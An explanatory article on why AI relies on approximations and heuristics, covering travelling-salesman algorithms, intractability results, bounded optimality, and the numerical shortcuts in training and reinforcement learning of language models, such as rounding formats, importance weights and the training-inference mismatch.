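# Approximations and heuristics in machine learning: why AI systems rely on them, the quirks they cause, and what happens as systems scale

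## What are approximations and heuristics, and why does AI need them?

An approximation is an easier computation used in place of an exact one. A heuristic is a rule that usually gives a good answer but isn't guaranteed to. Modern AI depends on both. Programs that play chess, steer cars or write text almost never compute the exact answer to the problem their designers set them, because doing so would take far too long or is impossible. These shortcuts make the systems work, but they also cause some of their odder mistakes.

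The travelling salesman problem, a standard test case in computer science, illustrates most of the relevant ideas. A salesman must visit 20 cities by the shortest route, starting and ending in his own. He has 19 choices for the first stop, 18 for the next and so on. Since a tour has the same length in either direction, there are 19!/2 different tours, or about 6 × 10^16. An exact method always returns the correct or optimal answer to the problem as stated, and the most obvious one here is to measure every tour and keep the shortest. At a billion tours a second, that takes almost two years. With 22 cities it takes about 800 years, and with 30 it takes about ten thousand times the age of the universe.

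In 1976 Nicos Christofides published a much faster procedure with a guarantee. It applies when distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning the direct way from one city to another is never longer than a detour through a third.

1. Find the shortest set of roads that connects all the cities. This network is no longer than the best tour, because deleting one leg of the best tour also leaves a set of roads that connects everything.
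2. Some cities now have an odd number of roads. Join these cities in pairs, choosing the pairs so that the added roads are as short as possible in total. The additions cost at most half the best tour: a salesman who followed the best tour but stopped only at the odd cities would travel legs that split into two alternative pairings, and the cheaper pairing makes up at most half the length.
3. Every city now has an even number of roads, so the salesman can travel each road exactly once and end at home. Wherever this walk would return him to a city he has already seen, he goes straight to the next new one, which by the triangle inequality never lengthens the trip.

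The resulting tour is at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one, for any number of cities. That bound remained the best known for more than forty years, until *A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP* (2020) lowered it by a very small amount.

Most people would improvise a simpler rule and always go to the nearest unvisited city. Rosenkrantz, Stearns and Lewis (1977), in *An Analysis of Several Heuristics for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, proved that when distances satisfy the triangle inequality, this rule gives a tour at most ½⌈log₂ n⌉ + ½ times as long as the optimum, where n is the number of cities and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The limit is 3 times the optimum for 20 cities, 5.5 times for 1,000, and 10.5 times for a million. They also constructed cases in which the ratio grows with the logarithm of n, so no constant bound exists. With 1,023 cities,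 for example, the rule can return a tour more than 3.7 times as long as the optimum. The rule does much better on ordinary maps, and Gutin, Yeo and Zverovich, in *Traveling Salesman Should not be Greedy*, report acceptable results in experiments with straight-line distances. But they also prove that if distances need not satisfy the triangle inequality, then for every number of cities some set of distances makes the rule return the worst possible tour.

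Whether a method counts as a heuristic or an approximation with a bound depends partly on what mathematicians have proved. Several fast methods had performed well in experiments before Rosenkrantz and colleagues worked out how far from the optimum the resulting tours could be. One of these methods, nearest insertion, starts with a small loop and repeatedly adds the outside city closest to it. It takes about as long to run as the nearest-city rule, and its tours are never more than twice as long as the shortest possible tour.

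### Intractable problems

Some exact methods are faster than checking every tour. A program that stores the shortest route through each subset of the cities needs roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps. For 20 cities, that is about 400 million steps, which a laptop completes in seconds. But each additional city still doubles the work, and 60 cities would need about 4 × 10^21 steps. Faster hardware helps little, because a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more cities in the same time.

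A problem of this kind is intractable, meaning that it can be solved in principle, but only with more computation than anyone could supply. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, where the work grows as some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would also yield one for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check once somebody supplies the solution. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is called NP-complete. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists, though nobody has proved it.

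The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, and accepting an approximate answer does not always make it easier. Rosenkrantz and colleagues, citing earlier work by Sahni and Gonzalez, note that if distances need not satisfy the triangle inequality, finding a tour guaranteed to be at most a thousand times the optimal length is as hard as solving an NP-complete problem.

Much of AI consists of drawing conclusions from uncertain evidence, deciding what to do, and learning from examples. All three tasks are intractable in the worst case.

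The classic tool for reasoning from uncertain evidence is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run between variables, often from causes to effects, and each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. A medical network might connect diseases to symptoms, and inference would mean computing the probability of a disease given the symptoms a doctor has observed. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that one can write any satisfiability problem (deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true) as a Bayesian network, so a fast method for exact inference would also solve every satisfiability problem quickly.

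Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that guaranteeing an accurate approximation is also intractable in general. The textbook treatment in *Probabilistic Inference* shows that estimating a probability to within any fixed error below 0.5 is NP-hard. A program that always answered 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5, so guaranteeing even slightly better accuracy is intractable in the worst case. Huggins adds that this also holds for randomised methods that need only be right with high probability, unless complexity theorists are wrong about how much randomness can help.

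Deciding what to do becomes harder when the decision-maker cannot see everything. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) studied problems in which each action moves the world from one state to another with some probability and brings some reward. If the decision-maker always sees the current state, the best policy, or rule for choosing the next action, can be found in time polynomial in the number of states, with or without a fixed end date. That is still impractical for chess, which has more than 10^40 positions. If the decision-maker sees only partial clues, like a poker player or a robot whose camera points one way, and there is a fixed end date, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problems and probably harder. They also found that in this case, most likely no optimal policy could run efficiently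 at the moment of action, even after unlimited computation in advance. For planning on partial clues with no fixed end date, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* showed that no procedure, however long it ran, could always determine whether a good enough policy exists.

### Neural networks and language models

In most current AI, learning means fitting a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, arranged as layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The weights and a few other constants are the network's parameters. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

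In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988, journal version 1992), Blum and Rivest studied a network with just three units, two that read the inputs and one that combines their outputs. Each unit gives +1 or −1 depending on whether its weighted sum passes a threshold. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of weights makes the network reproduce a given list of labelled examples. Geometrically, each of the two reading units divides the space of possible inputs with a plane, and the task is to find two planes that separate the positive examples from the negative ones. A fast method for this would also solve set splitting, an NP-complete problem that involves dividing a collection in two so that no listed group falls entirely on one side. Stephen Judd had already shown, for networks of less regular design, that the problem stays hard even if the network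 only has to get two-thirds of the examples right.

Engineers therefore use gradient descent to improve the parameters step by step instead of looking for the best possible ones. They define a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, compute which way each parameter should move to lower it, shift all the parameters a small step in that direction, and repeat. Suppose a network has a single parameter w, multiplies its input by w, and should turn the input 2 into 6. With squared error as the loss, the starting value w = 1 gives (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss there is −16, so a downhill step of 0.1 times the slope raises w to 2.6, where the loss is 0.64. The next step raises w to 2.92, close to the exact answer of 3, and lowers the loss to about 0.03.

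This toy problem has only one minimum, and gradient descent reaches it. The loss of a real network depends on billions of parameters, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find its lowest point. Gradient descent on such a network is therefore a heuristic by the definition above, though it works far better than one might expect from the theorems.

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. In the main phase of training, gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives more probability to the tokens that came next in a very large body of text. The system cannot compare every possible answer, since a vocabulary of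 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of length 20. It therefore builds its answer one token at a time, much as the salesman using the nearest-city rule builds his route one city at a time.

### What worst-case results leave open

All these theorems concern procedures that must succeed on every possible input. They don't imply that the inputs people care about are hard, and sometimes those inputs are easy. In the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, William Cook and his colleagues present the tour and prove that no reordering of the stops would save even one second of the estimated walking time. They also quote a newspaper's claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities.

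The method can prove that a tour is the shortest without checking every tour one by one. It starts from an easier problem in which a tour can be divided between roads, with half of it taking each branch of a fork. The shortest fractional solution can never be longer than the shortest real tour, so its length is a lower limit on the real tour's length. The program then raises this limit by adding rules that every real tour obeys. Where the rules alone are not enough, it splits the problem into cases. When the limit equals the length of a tour already found, that tour is the shortest.

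The tour came from a heuristic. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University had a route of 15,399,990 seconds within an hour of receiving the data. The next day he merged 47 such routes into one of 15,386,177 seconds, about 0.09 percent shorter, which proved to be optimal. The whole project took three months and roughly 44 years of processor time, nearly all of which went into proving that no shorter route existed. Smaller cases take very little computing time. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* reports 0.88 seconds on a desktop computer for an optimal route over 383 mountain peaks. Cook says the team may simply have been lucky with its methods on the large example, and that it lacks the computing resources to run enough trials to find out.

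The other hardness results have similar gaps. Dagum and Luby themselves found in 1997 that a randomised method can quickly approximate probabilities in Bayesian networks without extreme probabilities. Huggins explains that the hard cases need near-certainties because these let someone build a logic puzzle into the network. Blum and Rivest point out that examples that are hard for one network may be easy for another. They prove this for one variant of their three-unit network, whose examples can also be classified by a single unit that receives the products of all pairs of inputs along with the inputs themselves. Standard methods can fit that unit in polynomial time.

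If the usual conjectures hold, no procedure can be fast, fully general and guaranteed all at once. The Korean computation gave up speed, methods for special classes of network give up generality, and most present-day AI gives up some or all of the guarantee. *Probabilistic Inference* sorts approximate methods into those that return firm limits on the true value, those that are within a stated error most of the time (say, within 0.1 in 95 percent of cases), and those that make a best effort but may do badly in some cases. A large neural network ordinarily belongs in the third group.

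### Bounded rationality and bounded optimality

Economists and philosophers have traditionally called an agent rational if it always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it knows. By that standard, every shortcut is a defect. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon objected that real decision-makers have limited time, knowledge and powers of calculation, and proposed studying bounded rationality instead. He used the term "satisficing" for what people do, which *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) describes as taking the first option that meets some level of aspiration rather than continuing to look for the best.

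This describes much human behaviour well, but it gives a designer little to aim for. Russell and Subramanian make that complaint in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* and offer a stricter standard. They first explain what is wrong with the alternatives. A perfectly rational agent would take the best action at every instant, but choosing takes computation and computation takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial settings. The most general ideal agents in the theoretical literature cannot run on any computer. AI researchers had therefore aimed for what Russell and Subramanian call calculative rationality, in which a program eventually returns the choice that was right when it started. Their example is a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10^50 times too long.

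One might instead try to choose the best amount and kind of thinking for each decision. But that choice itself takes computation, and it is often a harder problem than the original decision. Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by comparing programs. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well as any other program that its machine could run:

l* = arg max V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M

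Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, E is the environment, and V is the expected utility the program actually achieves in E, including the effects of delays.

Suppose a delivery firm's computer has one second to plan a route before the van leaves. The best action is to drive the shortest tour, but a program that checks all 6 × 10^16 tours would find it two years late and be almost useless to the firm. Nearest insertion finds a reasonable route well within the second, and a program that spends the remaining time improving that route does better still. The bounded-optimal program is the one that performs best under these conditions among all the programs the computer can run. Whenever the exact method cannot meet the deadline, the bounded-optimal program will be an approximation. A well-chosen approximation is in this sense the rational choice, since replacing it with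 the exact method would leave the firm worse off.

The argument covers only well-chosen approximations, and finding the best program can itself be very hard. Russell and Subramanian construct provably bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as an example. They also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which a program meets if running it on a machine faster by some constant factor would let it match the best program on the original machine. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi consider bounded optimality often difficult to attain in practice. Nobody has shown that any trained language model is the best program for its hardware. The best program also depends on the environment E, so one that is optimal in one environment may do poorly in another.

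### Quirks, and three ways in which approximation can grow

A quirk is a recurring, unintended pattern in a system's behaviour or errors that comes from how people built or trained it. For example, the nearest-city rule skips cities that are slightly out of the way because another city is always closer, so the salesman has to make long trips at the end to visit them. Anyone who knows how the rule works can predict this pattern, unlike a random error.

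Whether a pattern counts as unintended depends on what people wanted from the system. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that when language models appear irrational, people are judging them by measures that differ from their training goals, and the models are not failing at those goals. A model trained to predict text may do exactly that, and so repeat a common misconception to a user who wanted the truth.

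The claim that approximation grows as AI systems scale up can mean three things. A larger system may contain more approximations. For example, a program that once only put stops in order may later estimate traffic and forecast demand too, using a shortcut for each. Each shortcut may also produce larger errors. In the worst case, the nearest-city rule does this, as the upper limit on its route length rises from 3 times the optimum at 20 cities to 5.5 times at 1,000. Or the errors may stay the same size but have more serious consequences. A route that is 10 percent too long makes a parcel van use more fuel, but it could delay an ambulance long enough for a patient to die.

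Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because the quantities they describe can move in opposite directions. Adding shortcuts can reduce the total error if each new one replaces a cruder guess. Errors can also become rarer per decision while the harm from them increases. A program that errs once in 1,000 decisions and makes ten decisions a day produces one error every 100 days. If it becomes ten times as reliable but makes a million decisions a day, it produces 100 errors a day, and a person is far less likely to catch each one.

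## Which approximations go into training a model?

Developers want a language model to give useful answers, but nobody can write usefulness as a formula that a computer can evaluate billions of times. They train the model mainly to predict the next token, because existing text supplies the right answer at every position. This objective is a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of what they want. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.25, the loss at that position is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, while a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11. The proxy works well because predicting text often takes knowledge. For example, a model can reliably complete "17 × 24 =" only if it can multiply. But the proxy also rewards a model for reproducing misconceptions that are common in the text.

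Each step of gradient descent on this proxy contains further approximations.

### Gradients, step sizes and rounding

The true gradient of the loss is an average over all the training data, which can be trillions of tokens. Computing it would take a full pass through the data for each small step, so training software averages over a mini-batch of B randomly chosen examples instead. This estimate is right on average, and its typical error falls as 1/√B. If the gradient for a single example typically differs from the true gradient by 8, a batch of 64 has an error of about 1, and a batch of 256 has an error of about 0.5. Because halving the error takes four times as many examples, past a certain batch size developers gain more by taking extra steps than by enlarging the batch.

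Noise also limits how large a step can safely be. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, give a standard bound on the expected gain from one step. Without systematic bias in the gradient, it reads:

expected gain ≥ η(1 − Lη/2)‖g‖² − (Lη²/2) × Var

Here η is the learning rate (the size of the step), g is the true gradient, L is the upper limit on how quickly the slope can change, and Var is the variance of the noise. For small steps, the first term shrinks in proportion to η and the second in proportion to η². Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore reduces progress about tenfold and the harm from noise a hundredfold.

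The ideal step also depends on curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. In the one-parameter example from the previous section, the slope at w = 1 is −16 and the curvature is 8. Dividing the size of the slope by the curvature gives a step of 2, which reaches the exact answer, w = 3. But for a model with n parameters, the curvature is a table of n² numbers, or 10^18 for a billion parameters.

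Most language models train with Adam or one of its variants, which store just two running averages per parameter: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. Each parameter moves by about η × m/√v. If its gradients keep the same sign, it moves by roughly η per step, whatever their size. If they keep changing sign, m stays near zero and the parameter hardly moves. In the one-parameter example with η = 0.1, Adam's first step moves the parameter from 1 to only 1.1, because 16/√256 = 1. Squared gradients are a crude guide to curvature. Reddi, Kale and Kumar showed in 2018 that Adam can fail to converge to the best answer even on a simple convex problem, where any local minimum is also the global minimum.

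Computers also round the real numbers in these formulas to fit in a small number of bits. The common format bf16 has 16 bits, one for the sign, eight for the scale and seven for the digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 falls halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. The result therefore depends on the order of addition, since (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256 while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

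Each layer of a neural network adds up thousands of products, and a graphics chip splits these sums into pieces that it adds in parallel. The order of addition can change the rounded result. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* that this order can depend on the hardware, the software routine and even the number of texts in the batch. Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which reduces the differences but doesn't remove them, so two programs that correctly implement the same formula can return different numbers.

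Developers accept this coarseness because bf16 covers a wide range, from about 10^−38 to 10^38. The older format FP16 also has 16 bits but uses ten of them for digits. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in bf16 and 1.00098 in FP16, but FP16 cannot represent anything above about 66,000, and it rounds very small gradients to zero. Software can avoid this rounding by multiplying the loss by a large factor and dividing the gradients by it afterwards, though this complicates training on many chips.

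### Reinforcement learning of language models

A model that predicts text well may still answer questions badly, so developers train it further with reinforcement learning. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, for example eight answers to a maths problem.
2. A program scores them. In maths it can check the final result. For open-ended questions the score often comes from a reward model, a network trained to imitate human or rule-based judgements.
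3. The software subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score to get its advantage. If two of the eight answers are right and score 1, the average is 0.25, so right answers have an advantage of +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25.
4. A gradient step raises the probability of every token in the answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others.
5. The updated model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

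The method uses a handful of answers to represent all the answers the model could have written. It also gives every token in an answer the same credit, so a false start that the model later corrected gets as much reinforcement as the step that solved the problem.

The calculation assumes that the answers are on-policy, meaning that they come from exactly the model that the step will update. But writing answers is slow, and developers often take several steps on each batch. After the first step the model has already changed. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from which GRPO borrows this part, limits how much the software can exploit old answers. For each token it maximises

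min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is the advantage and r is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. The clip function replaces any r outside the limits with the nearest limit. Suppose ε is 0.2, a token has become 1.5 times as probable, and its advantage is +1. The unclipped value is 1.5 and the clipped value 1.2, so the objective is 1.2. Raising the token's probability further would leave it at 1.2, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. With an advantage of −1 the two values are −1.5 and −1.2, and the minimum is −1.5. The gradient then still pushes the probability down, as it should for a bad token that has become more likely.

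Clipping is a heuristic because it removes the incentive to move a token's probability past the limits but doesn't prevent the movement. All tokens share the same parameters, so a step that improves one token can push another's probability far outside the limits. Developers also choose the limits by trial and error. Qi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use 0.28 as the upper limit, while Ma and colleagues use 0.27.

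### The training-inference mismatch

Generating answers can take about 80 percent of the time in each cycle, according to a measurement cited in *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from NVIDIA. Developers therefore generate answers with one program, the sampler, which is optimised for speed, and compute gradients with another, the trainer. Both load the same weights and should compute the same probability for any given token. But the sampler produces one token at a time while the trainer processes whole answers in parallel, so they add numbers in different orders and often use different routines. The resulting slight difference in probabilities, called the training-inference mismatch, makes training off-policy even when developers take only one step per batch.

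Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measure it with the mismatch ratio

k = p/q

where p is the trainer's probability for a token and q is the sampler's, both computed from the same weights. PPO's ratio r has a different job, since it tracks how the model has changed since it wrote the answer.

For most tokens, k is very close to 1, but there are exceptions. In one example from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer, with identical weights, gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break. The average gap in the paper was small, but in some batches the two programs' probabilities for a token differed by a factor of about 2.7.

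Even a modest gap between the trainer's and sampler's probabilities can bias training. Suppose a model has only two possible tokens, A and B. The trainer gives each a probability of 0.5, the sampler gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and every answer earns a reward of 1. The reward doesn't depend on the token, so there is nothing to learn. Writing A raises the model's preference for A by 0.5, and writing B lowers it by 0.5. If the sampler used the trainer's probabilities, these changes would cancel on average. Because it uses its own, the average change is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 towards A. The trainer then copies its new weights to the sampler, which again writes A a little too often, so the error compounds.

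In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) call this "drift" and consider it the main cause of instability. Subtracting the group average reduces drift but does not remove it, because the expected advantage is still positive partway through a promising answer and negative partway through a failing one.

### Importance weights

The standard remedy is to multiply each token's contribution by k. In the two-token example, A gets a weight of 0.5/0.6 and B gets 0.5/0.4, so the average push becomes 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. But k has no upper limit. A token with a probability of 0.05 in the trainer and 0.001 in the sampler gets a weight of 50, and a few such tokens can dominate a step. For one trained model, Yu and colleagues calculated that exact weights raised the bound on the gradient's squared random error to more than twenty times its value without weights.

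Practitioners therefore truncate the weights, using min(k, C) with a cap C of 2 or 3. The cap limits the noise but brings back some of the bias. Weighting each token separately also ignores the possibility that the sampler reached a different sentence in the first place. Multiplying the ratios of all the tokens in an answer would correct for this, but small discrepancies then accumulate. If every token had a ratio of 1.001, the product over 8,000 tokens would be almost 3,000.

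Where to put the cap is a question of its own. Yu and colleagues show that a given numerical disturbance affects k most when the trainer is unsure of the token:

k − 1 = (1 − p)(e^d − 1)

where d is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token. If the disturbance doubles the odds, k is 1.9 for a token with a probability of 0.1, but only 1.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99. A fixed cap therefore cuts mostly the uncertain tokens and lets equally abnormal disturbances through on confident ones. They replaced it with 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a constant, and report the best average over five maths benchmarks on all three models they tested. But the software stores probabilities in rounded form too. For very confident tokens, the new cap became narrower than the rounding error, and average accuracy fell from 34.78 to 29.02 percent until they put a floor under the factor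 1 − p.

### Does the mismatch cause collapse?

Training runs collapse for many reasons, such as badly chosen settings or faulty rewards. The most direct evidence that the mismatch can cause a collapse comes from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, which introduces VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. VeXact uses the same model code as the trainer and fixes the order of every addition. When a 30-billion-parameter model was trained with an ordinary sampler, it improved at first but declined after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The run with VeXact kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. The runs were otherwise the same, so the mismatch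 alone was enough to cause the decline.

PPO-style clipping did not solve the problem. The denominator of its ratio r is the token's old probability, which the software can either recompute in the trainer or take from the sampler's records. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, VeXact kept the training reward around 0.93. With recomputed probabilities, the reward dropped to about 0.40 within 650 steps, recovered somewhat, and fell almost to zero after step 1,665. With the sampler's probabilities, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. The trainer was then improving its own version of the probabilities, and those improvements did not always carry over to the sampler. In the first ten steps of one run, 17.3 percent of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction given their advantage, compared with none under VeXact.

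### Number format or routing?

Qi and colleagues trace the mismatch to bf16 and propose using FP16 in both programs. FP16 has three extra bits of precision, which make rounding eight times finer, and they measured a gap over whole answers about 24 times smaller. To test this in training, they selected 1,460 maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20 and 80 percent of the time, so a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. In bf16, GRPO without a correction peaked at 73 percent in one software package and 84 percent in another, then collapsed. Token-level truncated weights raised the peaks to 82 and 88 percent, but training still collapsed. Weighting whole answers and discarding those with extreme ratios kept training stable, but it was slow and stopped at 95 percent. A simple method in FP16 reached 99 percent.

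Training in bf16 was also stable when only the sampler used 32-bit numbers, but generation took nearly three times as long. Using bf16 did little harm to the model's answers, since its scores before reinforcement learning were about the same in bf16, FP16 and 32-bit arithmetic. The instability came from numerical differences between the sampler and the training program.

Ma and colleagues found a further source of disagreement in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many sub-networks called experts, and a small router activates only the few that score highest for the current token. If two experts are nearly tied for the last spot, a rounding error can swap them and send the token through different parameters. The researchers had a sampler answer 2,048 maths problems with a 30-billion-parameter model, then ran the same text through the trainer. About 10 percent of the routers chose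 different experts, and 94 percent of tokens went through a different expert in at least one layer. The gap between the two programs' probabilities, measured by KL divergence, was about 2.4 times as large as in a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

Their remedy, routing replay, records the sampler's choice of experts and makes the trainer use the same ones. This halved the gap, almost to the level of the dense model, and slowed training by about 3 percent. In one set of experiments, uncorrected GRPO collapsed at step 60 and GRPO with truncated weights at step 105, while the run with replay lasted all 180 steps and reached the highest score. By the time the uncorrected run collapsed, the sampler's and trainer's probabilities differed by more than a factor of two on over 10 percent of tokens. With replay, that share stayed below 0.01 percent. In another set, which started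 from a model without the extra fine-tuning, truncated weights also prevented collapse and scored only 1.5 points lower than replay.

Routing cannot be the whole explanation, since dense models have no routers and collapse too. Routing seems instead to amplify rounding errors. Yu and colleagues reached a similar view from statistics on the mismatch. Rounding accounted for the many small discrepancies, while differences in routing accounted for much of the long tail of large ones.

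### Learning rates and a growing mismatch

Zhang and colleagues dispute that precision is the root cause. Their dense 4-billion-parameter model collapsed at around step 300 in bf16, and it did much the same in FP16. Most importance-weighting methods only delayed the collapse, but token-level truncated weights prevented it. The mismatch grew during training along with the gradient noise, and a learning rate ten times smaller suppressed it. If the mismatch came only from the number format, the size of the updates should not have mattered so much.

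Since a small learning rate wastes time early on, they looked for a warning sign and found that the answers tripled in length within a few steps, long before the collapse. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, the gradient error caused by the mismatch is at most proportional to the square of the answer's length. Their schedule halves the learning rate after about 1.8 times as many steps as the answers took to lengthen, then halves it again at the same interval until it reaches a tenth of the original rate. This stabilised both the 4-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one. With a factor of about 2.3, the cut came too late for the smaller model. The factor of 1.8 comes from these two models alone, so the schedule is a heuristic that has had little testing.

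The FP16 results conflict, but the experiments involved different models and training problems. They show that switching to FP16 does not always fix such problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that training eventually moves the weights into regions where the network magnifies rounding errors.

### Numerical discrepancy and policy lag

Rounding is not the only reason the sampler and the trainer disagree. Many systems keep generating answers while the trainer updates the model, so the sampler is working with old weights. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two effects by running the trainer a second time with the sampler's old weights:

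log p_new − log q = (log p_new − log p_old) + (log p_old − log q)

The first bracket is the policy lag, which comes from the trainer's own updates, and the second is the numerical discrepancy between the programs. In experiments with small dense models, one sampler used 8-bit numbers and another kept its initial weights throughout 40 steps of training. The 8-bit sampler's numerical discrepancy stayed at around 2 percent per token. The other sampler's policy lag grew a hundredfold, because the bias it caused fed into the next update and increased the lag further.

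The two effects respond to different corrections. The test covered both truncated weights and score centering, the method that Marek and Ryabinin propose against drift. Score centering calculates the average push that the sampler's probabilities would produce regardless of reward, which was 0.1 in the two-token example, and subtracts it. The test used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

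| Correction (0.6-billion-parameter model) | Accuracy with 8-bit sampler | Accuracy with outdated sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |
| On-policy training, for comparison | 46.5% | 46.5% |

Score centering fully corrected for the coarse numbers but did poorly with old weights, and no correction for old weights came close to on-policy training. Li and colleagues combined several corrections in one method. It applies score centering to the numerical part of the mismatch, clips the part caused by lag, and sends the sampler fresh weights when the importance ratios become too uneven. With the outdated sampler, this method reached 31.7 percent, no better than the simpler combination in the table. It did better than the other corrections in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, where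 the fresh weights prevented collapses that the others failed to prevent.

In the same test, the model strayed further from on-policy training with PPO's clipping than without it. Clipping used a ratio that compared the model with its state just before each batch, so the ratio didn't include the older lag. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) also finds that score centering can work less well as the sampler's weights get older, including on maths problems with a mixture-of-experts model.

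The numerical discrepancy probably does not stay fixed in longer runs. Zhang and colleagues took one step per batch with fresh answers, which leaves no policy lag, and their mismatch still grew as the run approached collapse. Qiu and colleagues also took one step per batch, and their mismatch stayed stable in a dense model but rose steadily in a mixture-of-experts model. Li and colleagues measured a constant value, but only over 40 steps and with small dense models that had not begun to fail.

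Most of the rival explanations are therefore compatible. Rounding creates the initial disagreement, and routers can magnify it. Each update on the resulting data can make the next disagreement larger, which is why smaller steps help. How much each part contributes probably depends on the model and the software. Marek and Ryabinin had trouble finding realistic settings where the mismatch was severe enough to tell the best corrections apart within a few hours of computing. With mild rounding, their 30-billion-parameter model trained for 800 steps without any correction and did about as well as with one.

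Developers could avoid the numerical discrepancy by making both programs add in the same order, but they would lose some of the speed that led them to use two programs. Many are instead accepting a larger discrepancy in exchange for more speed. Qiu and colleagues cut the sampler's numbers to 8 bits, which made generation 10 to 20 percent faster for a dense model and 30 to 50 percent faster for a mixture-of-experts model. The dense model lost accuracy, but using truncated weights restored it to the level of the bf16 run. Policy lag would remain even if the arithmetic were perfect. In training on programming tasks, some attempts finish in minutes and others take hours or days, so the model has often changed by the time the last ones come in.

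## Which approximations go into running a trained model?

Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed. The model then repeats one long calculation for every token of every answer, and a large provider runs it for millions of people, so even small savings in computation add up. Suppose a user asks how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". The software takes shortcuts when it splits the question into tokens, when it passes them through the network's layers and when it picks the tokens of the reply one at a time.

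### Splitting text into tokens

Most language models divide text by byte-pair encoding. Before training the model, developers run a program over a large sample of text. The program starts with single bytes, which correspond to letters in plain English text, and joins the most frequent neighbouring pair, such as "t" and "h", into a new unit. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. The tokeniser then applies the same merges in the same order to each question the model receives.

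A model could instead process text letter by letter, but "strawberry" would then take ten steps rather than two or three. Every predicted token requires a lot of computation, as *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) explains, so tokenisers give common sequences of letters their own tokens.

The drawback is that the model receives a number that stands for "berry" instead of its letters. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives this as the reason models, until recently, confidently miscounted the r's in "strawberry". But the split doesn't destroy the information, because letter counts add up across tokens, as *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves. If the tokens are "str", "aw" and "berry", the number of r's is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. A model that had learned the letter counts of every token could add them, though ordinary text seldom states these counts.

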